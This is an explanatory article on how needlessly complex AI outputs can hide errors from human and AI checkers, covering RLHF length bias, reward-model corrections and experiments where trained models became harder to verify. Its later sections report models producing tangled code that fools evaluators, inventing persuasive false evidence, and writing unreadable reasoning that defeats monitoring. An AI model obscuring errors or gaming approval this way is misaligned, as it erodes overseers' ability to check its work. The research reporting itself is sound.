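# Needless complexity in AI outputs and human verification

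## What needless complexity is and how it can hide an error

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code, proofs and explanations that people have to check. Some of these outputs are longer or more complicated than the task requires. This worries AI safety researchers because people supervise these systems largely by reading their outputs, both during training and in everyday use, and a reader may miss an error in a cluttered answer that they would spot in a plain one. The evidence on how often this happens, and on what developers can do about it, is mixed so far.

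Take a small programming task. A shop ships orders of 50 euros or more free and charges 5 euros to ship anything less. Given a list of prices in whole euros, a function should return what the customer pays. Here is a short solution in the programming language Python:

```python
def total(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    if subtotal > 50:
        return subtotal
    return subtotal + 5
```

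And here is a longer one:

```python
def add_up(prices):
    subtotal = 0
    if len(prices) > 0:
        for price in prices:
            if price != 0:
                subtotal = subtotal + price
    return subtotal

def ships_free(subtotal):
    if subtotal <= 0:
        return False
    elif subtotal > 0 and subtotal <= 50:
        return False
    else:
        return True

def shipping_fee(subtotal):
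    if ships_free(subtotal):
        return 0
    else:
        return 5

def total(prices):
    subtotal = add_up(prices)
    fee = shipping_fee(subtotal)
    if fee > 0:
        return subtotal + fee
    else:
        return subtotal
```

Both programs contain the same bug. They return 55 for an order of exactly 50 euros, when the customer should pay 50. In the short version, the mistake is in the third line, where `> 50` should be `>= 50`, and someone who has just read "50 euros or more" has a fair chance of seeing it. In the long version, it is in the eleventh of 26 lines, and the code there picks out the orders that do *not* ship free, so the reader has to reverse the shop's rule before comparing the two. Much of the surrounding code has no effect. Skipping prices of zero cannot change a sum, the loop would not run on an empty list even without the test for one, and `subtotal > 0` is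 always true by the time the program reaches it.

### What counts as needless

Needless complexity is length or structure that someone could remove without making the output less correct, less complete or harder to check. A minimal sufficient solution is an output that meets the whole task and contains only what is needed to do the task or check the result. The five-line function would be one if its bug were fixed.

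Material that helps a reader check an output is not needless, even if it has no effect when the program runs. Suppose the programmer had put the comment "orders of 50 or more ship free" above the faulty line. The rule would then be right next to the code that breaks it. A test of the 50-euro case also helps with checking, as does an intermediate step in a calculation that lets a reader confirm the result piece by piece. People who review AI-written code often want more of this material. Respondents to a survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) described asking AI agents to explain suspicious logic, using AI to design tests, and splitting large changes into smaller ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about reviewing, suggests one reason is that AI-written code tends to come without a design rationale, so the reviewer has to work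 out what the code is for before checking whether it does it.

Some complexity comes from the problem itself. If the shop charged different fees for five countries and exempted books, any correct program would need to handle those cases and a reviewer would need to follow them. It is sometimes hard to tell whether complexity is needless. A check for negative prices is needless only if the shop's other software already rules them out, so a reviewer has to know the task and often the system around it to judge.

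Length is a poor guide on its own. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, a guide to software testing for the US standards agency NIST, show one function of 282 lines with no branches at all and another of 30 lines with 28 independent paths through it. Cutting can also go too far:

```python
def total(p): return (t := sum(p)) + 5 * (t <= 50)
```

This single line does the same thing as the five-line version and has the same bug. It relies on Python treating a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the fee is either 5 or nothing. Few people would choose to review it over the longer version. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same worry with a compressed sorting routine of the sort that a very capable and badly aligned AI might write for speed or brevity. The example is schematic, not something observed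 in a model. Such code lacks legibility, which is how well people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by reading them. When the checker is another model instead of a person, the property is called checkability here, and its formal definition comes later with the training method built on it.

### Why the people checking are short of time

An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI output is correct before anyone uses or rewards it. The rewarding happens in training, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, often by showing two answers and asking which is better. They then train a separate reward model to predict those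 judgements as scores. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that score well. If raters prefer longer answers even when they are no more correct, the reward model can learn the same preference, and training then favours longer answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward, which help explain why developers don't just use better raters. The first is correctness, which is what developers really want to reward. Establishing it typically takes experts, sometimes several, working without a time limit, and that is too expensive at the scale of training. The second is the judgment of individual people working under a time limit, which developers can usually pay for. Collecting even these judgments for every output during training would be too slow, so developers use a third, the score from a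 reward model that stands in for the raters and inherits their weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues add that companies often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. A rater who can see the full output but has no time to read it, they argue, is in much the same position as one who can see only part of it. This applies directly to long outputs. As an example of a partial view, they describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to position itself between the viewer and the object instead of moving toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

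Experiments on legibility set similar limits. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for the solution to a grade-school maths problem, and warned raters that they might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design".

Outside training, the overseer is often a programmer reviewing a patch, a set of proposed changes to existing code. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, but not of reading it. One participant interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it, and another said the bottleneck was moving to review.

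### How researchers measure complexity and checking

The simplest measure is size, in words for prose and lines for code. Not counting blank lines, the long program above has 26 lines and the short one has five.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Watson and McCabe define it using a diagram of a function, in which points stand for statements and arrows for the possible moves between them. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus 2. Counting the decisions and adding 1 is quicker by hand. According to *Introduction to Code Metrics*, in the documentation for the Python measuring tool Radon, each `if`, `elif`, loop, `and` and `or` counts as a decision, while an `else` adds nothing. The short program has one decision, so its complexity is 2. The four functions of the long program score 4, 4, 2 and 2.

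The total is 12, but no single function comes near 10, the limit McCabe originally proposed. The measure applies to one function at a time, so a program can pass even if it has clutter spread over many small functions. Code with a low score can also still be hard to read. The dense one-liner scores 1, the lowest possible value, because it has no branches.

The function `ships_free` scores 4, but only three of its paths can run, because `subtotal > 0` cannot be false at that point. Watson and McCabe use a function with the same two numbers as their example of unnecessary complexity. They explain that the extra logic requires extra tests, that those tests may look the same as others in terms of what the software does, and that no test can reach some of the logic. They add that the extra logic can also be a sign that the original programmer did not understand the code.

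Another approach is to compare an AI's solution with a human one for the same task. The AI's solution can be the simpler of the two. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found an average cyclomatic complexity of 3.48 in human-written Java and between 1.83 and 2.35 in the AI-written equivalents. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also describes generated code as often compact, and advises reviewers not to look only for excessive complexity. A human solution is an imperfect standard because it may have clutter of its own, or it may be longer because it handles cases that the AI's version ignores.

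All of these describe the output. To find out whether people can check it, researchers give them a mix of right and wrong outputs and compare their verdicts with the truth. The error rate is the share of all verdicts that are mistaken. The false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of *wrong* outputs that the checker judges correct, so it is the more relevant measure for hidden errors. The two rates can differ widely. If 20 of 100 programs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything has an error rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 100%. A reviewer who rejects everything has an error rate of 80% and a false acceptance rate of 0%.

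### A simple model of review

A little arithmetic helps to show how excess could raise the false acceptance rate. What follows is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Suppose that an output contains one error, and that

*chance of catching the error = share of the output read × chance of noticing an error in a part that is read.*

A reviewer has 600 seconds and needs 10 seconds per line, so they can read 60 lines. If the error is in one of the lines they read, they have a 0.8 chance of noticing it in plain code and a 0.6 chance in intricate code.

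| Solution | Share read | Chance of noticing | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plain lines | all | 0.8 | 80% |
| 40 intricate lines | all | 0.6 | 60% |
| 120 plain lines | half | 0.8 | 40% |
| 120 intricate lines | half | 0.6 | 30% |

If the reviewer approves any solution in which they see no error, the false acceptance rate is the share of errors they miss, which is 20% for the short, plain solution and 70% for the long, intricate one.

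Two things go wrong between the first row and the last. Extra lines leave the reviewer less attention for each one, and intricate lines obscure the error even from someone looking straight at it. These problems need different remedies, because doubling the reviewer's time to 1,200 seconds brings the 120 plain lines back up to 80% but the intricate ones only to 60%. In this model, length does no harm until the reviewer doesn't have time to read everything. The two shop programs would take 50 and 260 seconds to read, so a reviewer with ten minutes can finish both, and any extra difficulty with the longer one comes from obscurity.

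By the same arithmetic, helpful additions can make an error easier to catch. If 20 lines of tests and comments lengthen the 40-line solution to 60 lines and raise the chance of noticing the error to 0.9, the reviewer still reads all of it and now catches the error 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every line is equally likely to be read, but people tend to start at the top. For someone who reads in order and stops when time runs out, the 40% in the third row is the average of 80% if the error is in the first half and zero if it is in the second. *First Come First Served* (2022) found that files shown earlier drew more comments across 219,476 sets of proposed changes to Java projects. In its experiment with 106 participants, the odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 26%. Position made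 no difference for the other type of defect. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) links the loss of attention toward the end of a change to how demanding and slow reviewing is.

The model also covers only errors contained in a single line. Some bugs come from a conflict between two lines, and a reviewer who reads a random half of the code will see both lines only about a quarter of the time. Other bugs come from missing code, so no line contains them.

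The reading speed and the chance of noticing an error are not really fixed either. Intricate code probably takes longer to read, besides making errors harder to notice. At 15 seconds a line, the last row of the table falls from 30% to 20%. Conscientious reviewers may take more time, in which case the needless complexity lengthens the review instead of causing missed bugs. Tidy code has its own risk, since practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* report that polish can make reviewers less vigilant. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

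A reviewer can also check code by running it. For an order of 20 and 30 euros, both shop programs give 55 instead of 50, and the extra 21 lines don't make that error harder to see. The extra lines matter most to a reviewer who has to find the bug by reading, or who needs to read the code to think of testing a total of exactly 50 euros.

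## Why reward models favour longer answers, and when they favour shorter ones

The reward model in RLHF has to turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer on its own. Developers train it on records that each hold a prompt, the answer a rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

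*P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).*

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The records don't include the raters' reasons, so if longer answers won more often, giving some credit for length will improve the fit.

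Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One answer is 300 tokens longer than another, but would score 1 point lower if length didn't count. The extra length adds 1.5 points, so the longer answer scores 0.5 points higher, and the formula predicts that it wins about 62% of comparisons. At equal length, it would win 27%. With 200 extra tokens instead of 300, the two answers would score the same.

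In the last step of RLHF, the language model trains on the reward model's scores. This can turn a modest preference for length into a strong one, because extra length scores well on almost every prompt. Developers limit this by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty may not be enough, because strong optimisation pushes a model toward kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

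### Length in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models, small by today's standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human ratings of answers to general questions. Stack has answers to technical questions, with upvotes in place of ratings. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both of the answers being compared, one under instructions to be unhelpful.

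| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored barely better after training than before, so nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. On Stack, answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

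The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the untrained one 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results, because when the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, the WebGPT answers were even longer (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have changed the content too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

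On WebGPT, reward and length correlated at 0.72, even though raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time (first two rows of the table). That preference alone would justify scoring the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher. Singhal and colleagues traced the strong correlation to how the reward model learned. On most pairs, it never became confident either way. The few pairs it learned easily were mostly ones where raters preferred the longer answer, and its most confident mistakes were mostly cases where it scored the longer answer higher but the rater preferred the shorter one. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

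A reward model can favour length much more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from, so its scores are a poor guide to how those people judge. Even the raters' own choices are weak evidence of whether they catch errors. A rater may see a mistake in the longer answer and still prefer it for its detail, or may miss a mistake in both answers and choose the shorter one. The length data do explain why people so often have long outputs to check.

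These correlations also do not establish length bias, which is a change in score caused by length when correctness stays the same. Longer answers in these datasets may have contained more useful information, and a good reward model would score them higher for that.

### How benchmarks correct for length

The same problem affects the leaderboards that rank chatbots. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline was a version of GPT-4. Against its own ordinary answers, it won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

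Their remedy was to estimate what the score would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

*P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).*

The model term represents the general quality of the two models, and the instruction term represents how hard each task is for them. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off as that difference grows, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected score. This narrowed the range of the baseline model's scores across concise and detailed prompts to between 41.9% and 51.6%. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places.

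A developer could also exploit a correction like this by cutting answers short on the questions a model handles badly, so that the failures look like an effect of brevity and the formula compensates for them. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers. With the length correction, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for an improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07). The corrected benchmark agrees well with people's preferences, but the voters may also reward surface features. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people showed similar biases in the data they examined.

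### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers from reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for this preference, four recent and one from 2023. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because an answer to such a problem can be made longer or shorter and still be correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

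| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Concise, after correction | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

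The older model did no better than chance on answers of similar length, so its 83.7% must mostly reflect a preference for padding rather than skill. The test padded only correct answers. If the wrong answers had been longer instead, the model would probably have chosen those.

All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. The AllenAI model scored a short wrong answer above a concise correct one in 19% of pairs, and above a padded correct one in 44%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity, but which overcorrected. Part of the drop may be justified if the fairly small model that wrote the padding, under instructions to make the solution at least two to three times longer, added confusion or mistakes.

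The newer models don't always prefer shorter answers. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, their scores still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Those figures pool different prompts, some of which need longer answers. Across 64 ordinary answers to the same maths problem, the newer models' correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the older model. The penalty therefore seems to apply more to heavy padding than to normal variation in length.

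#### Removing the length signal

The last two columns of the table show a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for padded answers, averaged the lists for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that separates padded from concise text. For any new answer with representation *h*, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

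*h (corrected) = h − (p · h) p.*

If each list has only two numbers, and *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4). The reward model then calculates its score from that list.

For the AllenAI model, the gap between concise and padded answers fell from 25 points to about 6. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The older model did no better than chance on either kind of answer after the correction, which removed its shortcut but could not teach it to recognise correct maths. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

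The practical gain is smaller than the table suggests. Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many candidate answers. When the five models each picked from 64 answers to each maths problem, the correction raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the older model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points. Ordinary candidates seldom differ in length as much as the padded and concise answers did, so there was little bias to correct. The method also works only when a bias lies mostly along one direction. It failed to remove the models' tendency to reward agreement with the user, and correcting for a single feature can redirect a bias instead of eliminating it.

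### Scoring one step at a time

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole. Developers use them to find where a calculation goes wrong or to choose between several attempts. For each step, the model assigns one number to "correct" and another to "incorrect", and the step's score is the exponential of the first divided by the sum of both exponentials. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to two verdicts instead of two answers.

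Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested reward models for length bias by making reasoning steps longer without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword the step. The longer versions consistently scored higher. This is more direct evidence of bias than a correlation across different answers, because the logic of each step was meant to stay the same.

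Their correction, also called CoLD, trains a second model alongside the first. Training pushes the second model's output to follow length as closely as possible, and pushes the step scores to be unrelated to length. It also rewards the two together for telling correct steps from incorrect ones. When the system later scores a step, it calculates

*corrected score = (r − c) × s − α × length,*

where *r* is the original score, *s* is the second model's output squeezed to between 0 and 1, and *c* and *α* are constants that the developers set.

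The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each problem in two maths benchmarks, and used the scores to choose one. With CoLD, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and they were 41% shorter. A plain length penalty shortened them by 10% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.2%. When two other models wrote the solutions, CoLD raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zheng and colleagues warn that shorter solutions are not necessarily better, because a scorer that rewards brevity too strongly can pass over necessary steps.

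### AI judges and needlessly complex code

Developers also use general-purpose language models to judge outputs directly, both for benchmarks and to provide training rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that training a model on an AI judge's verdicts also optimises it for the judge's biases. If judges favoured complicated code, training on their verdicts could lead models to produce it, even if the judges had no preference for length.

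Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, looked for such a preference. They collected correct and incorrect human solutions to beginners' programming problems and asked AI judges whether each one was correct. They then inserted a function that the program never calls, a clear case of needless complexity, and asked again. Adding one such function shifted the verdicts by about 3 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. On Python code, GPT-4o became stricter, approving 33% of wrong programs instead of 37%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, approving 43% instead of 37%.

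Adding more unused functions had a clearer effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only judge that the researchers tested this way:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 37% |
| 1 | 82% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 40% |
| 4 | 85% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 55% |
| 8 | 89% | 53% |

The right-hand column shows the false acceptance rate, here with a model as the checker. Much of the rise is general leniency, since the judge also approved more of the correct programs. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, fell less, from about 72% to 68%. Even when the prompt asked the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict, adding one unused function raised its false acceptance rate by 5 points, compared with 7 under the ordinary prompt.

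Adding eight extra functions made the wrong programs more than five times as long, so the judge may have been responding to length alone. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the extra functions themselves. It also tested only code that never runs, so it doesn't show how judges respond to convoluted logic that the program uses. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

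An AI judge can change its verdict even when the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code, and added a cue in favour of one of them, such as a long note justifying it. Accuracy rose when the cue favoured the better code and fell, often sharply, when it favoured the worse. The verbosity cue was among those with large effects on two small open models. The judges were again responding to something other than complexity, here the words around the code. Neither experiment covered proofs, so they don't show whether AI judges prefer an elaborate proof to a simple one.

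Moon and colleagues came closest to testing obscurity without extra structure when they replaced variable names such as `total_sum` with 24 random letters, which adds characters but no lines or branches. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on Python rose from 37% to 45%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on C++ rose from 21% to 33%. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, longer random names generally made the judge more lenient, while single-letter names made it slightly stricter. People would probably react differently, since earlier research suggests that they find code with meaningless names harder to understand. A human reviewer might reject such code or ask for a rewrite, so an AI judge's leniency is weak evidence about what a person would approve.

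## Whether training for approval or correctness makes outputs harder to check

Measuring whether training makes a model's errors harder to catch requires testing people on its outputs from before and after the training. Two groups did this in 2024, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, while Wen and colleagues rewarded models for outputs that people were likely to approve. In both experiments, people made more mistakes when checking outputs from after the training. But complexity was only one of several ways the outputs had changed.

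### Rewarding only the final answer

Kirchner and colleagues started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that already had some training on human-written maths. The model wrote out solutions to grade-school problems and was rewarded when a program checked its final answer and it matched the known one. The working was not rewarded, however clear it was, although the model faced a small drift penalty of the kind used in RLHF.

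Accuracy rose, and the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text became largely unintelligible, though it still ended in the right answer. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply. A second method isn't always needless, since a reader can use it to cross-check the first, but garbled text can't be used this way.

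To measure the effect on people, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions from the starting model and from steps 3,000 and 7,000 were valid. They later excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and were told to overlook clumsy language and concentrate on the maths. One sample solution, about the combined weight of five animals and their container, runs to roughly 200 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, so they would not reach most of a similar solution that worked the problem three times.

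The contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate when judging the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a public summary of the research, reports that they made "nearly twice as many errors".

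That figure includes both wrong solutions that people approved and correct ones they rejected, so it doesn't show that they approved twice as many wrong solutions. The researchers classed a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, but they asked contractors to judge the whole solution. A careful contractor might reject a garbled solution that reached the right answer, which would count as a mistake.

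The choice of problems could also have affected the comparison. The researchers left out problems where the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Training changes which problems are left out, so the problems that remained for the trained model may have been harder to judge for reasons unrelated to writing style.

The experiment also does not separate length from garbling, since no comparison held one fixed while the other changed. Kirchner and colleagues used a single, fairly easy set of problems. They note that they could have stopped training earlier, when solutions were less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

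### Unreadable reasoning in later models

Developers now widely use outcome rewards to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Users may never read this text, but developers want to monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects examples of chains of thought becoming hard to follow. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported "poor readability" in its model R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switching made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance. The research organisation METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's internal reasoning during its evaluation of the OpenAI model.

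Unreadable reasoning may be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which performance fell considerably when the researcher removed the illegible parts. Such text is not needless while the model is working out its answer, but a developer could still leave it out of the solution an overseer receives.

Examples from finished models can't show that outcome rewards caused the problem, so Sullivan and Koller ran a controlled comparison. They trained three small models on grade-school maths in two ways, with outcome rewards and by imitating human-written solutions, and repeated each kind of training five times. Other small models then read the opening part of a solution, from none of it up to nine tenths, and guessed the trained model's answer without seeing the problem. Better guesses meant the working was easier to follow.

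For two of the models, Llama and Gemma, readers did worse with the outcome-trained versions, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. For the third, Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that odd language develops when a model has to find new ways to solve problems, and not when training brings out what it can already do. This conclusion is tentative because Qwen is the only example of the second case. For Llama and Gemma, the comparison shows that the outcome-trained versions' working was less readable than working modelled on human solutions, but not that it became less readable than it was before training.

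The outcome-trained versions of Llama and Gemma also had trouble following one another's outputs. Five training runs that started with the same model and the same problems seem to have produced models that use language differently, so a model with the same training may not be a reliable monitor.

#### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller also offer a mathematical argument that it does. They define a model's language drift by comparing how likely people and the model are to write each possible text, where a text includes both the working and the answer:

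*drift = average over problems of Σ P(people write the text) × ln [P(people write the text) / P(model writes the text)].*

Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if it almost never writes things that people often write. It has been proved that imitating a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift, that outcome rewards do not, and that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

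The second proof is weaker evidence about readability than it first appears, because drift can grow without any change in the working. Suppose people always write good working for a problem but miscopy the final answer 10% of the time. A model that writes the same working but miscopies 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14. If it miscopies only 0.01% of the time, its drift is 0.60. Drift grows without limit as the miscopying rate approaches zero, even though the working remains just as readable.

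Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can lie entirely in the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like working followed by a right answer would no longer mean what it used to. That may be true of very hard problems. The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost for a given amount of readability, and Sullivan and Koller did not test the trade-off experimentally.

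#### Longer reasoning can be easier to use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave progressively longer portions of each one to two weaker models, and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem correctly. They included only problems that all 12 of the stronger models had solved. Five of the 12 show how far length and usefulness can come apart:

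| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) | Rank for usefulness to weaker models (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |

Concise reasoning can leave out steps that a weaker model needs, even if a strong one doesn't. Those steps help with checking, so they aren't needless.

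Across all the models, accuracy and usefulness correlated at −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. This relationship is weak and has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and the three most useful. The models also differ in much besides their training rewards, so the correlation can't show what effect those rewards had.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a related test of whether a verifier can reach one unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. The conclusion in its title comes from experiments with Qwen2.5 models.

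The readers in these later studies were models, so the results concern checkability, not legibility to people. A reader can also follow reasoning without finding the mistake in it, and in Sullivan and Koller's test, a reader that correctly predicts a wrong answer gets full marks. The contractors' results from 2024 are therefore still the more direct evidence about overseers, even though the models were older.

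### Rewarding what people are likely to approve

Wen and colleagues studied programming and reading comprehension. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

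Ten students with Python experience then judged programs for 250 problems, without knowing whether the model wrote each program before or after the training. They could write tests and run the code, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators judged answers to 250 questions about long passages. The researchers trained the answering model with two reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and the other from judgements of answers to this kind of question.

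| | Programming | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +14.3 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Error rate before and after training | 31.3% → 45.7% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| False acceptance rate before and after training | 29.6% → 47.9% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators of programs put in at least as much effort the second time, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors, but with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

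The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code) and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the starting model put its main logic in a function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model solved the same problem with tangled nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. Its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting model's program, which the evaluators rejected, passed 58.3%.

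In reading comprehension, training mostly changed the content of the arguments. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. These results concern persuasion and provide little evidence about complexity.

### Problems with the training setup

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code behind these experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that the experiments show this happening under standard training.

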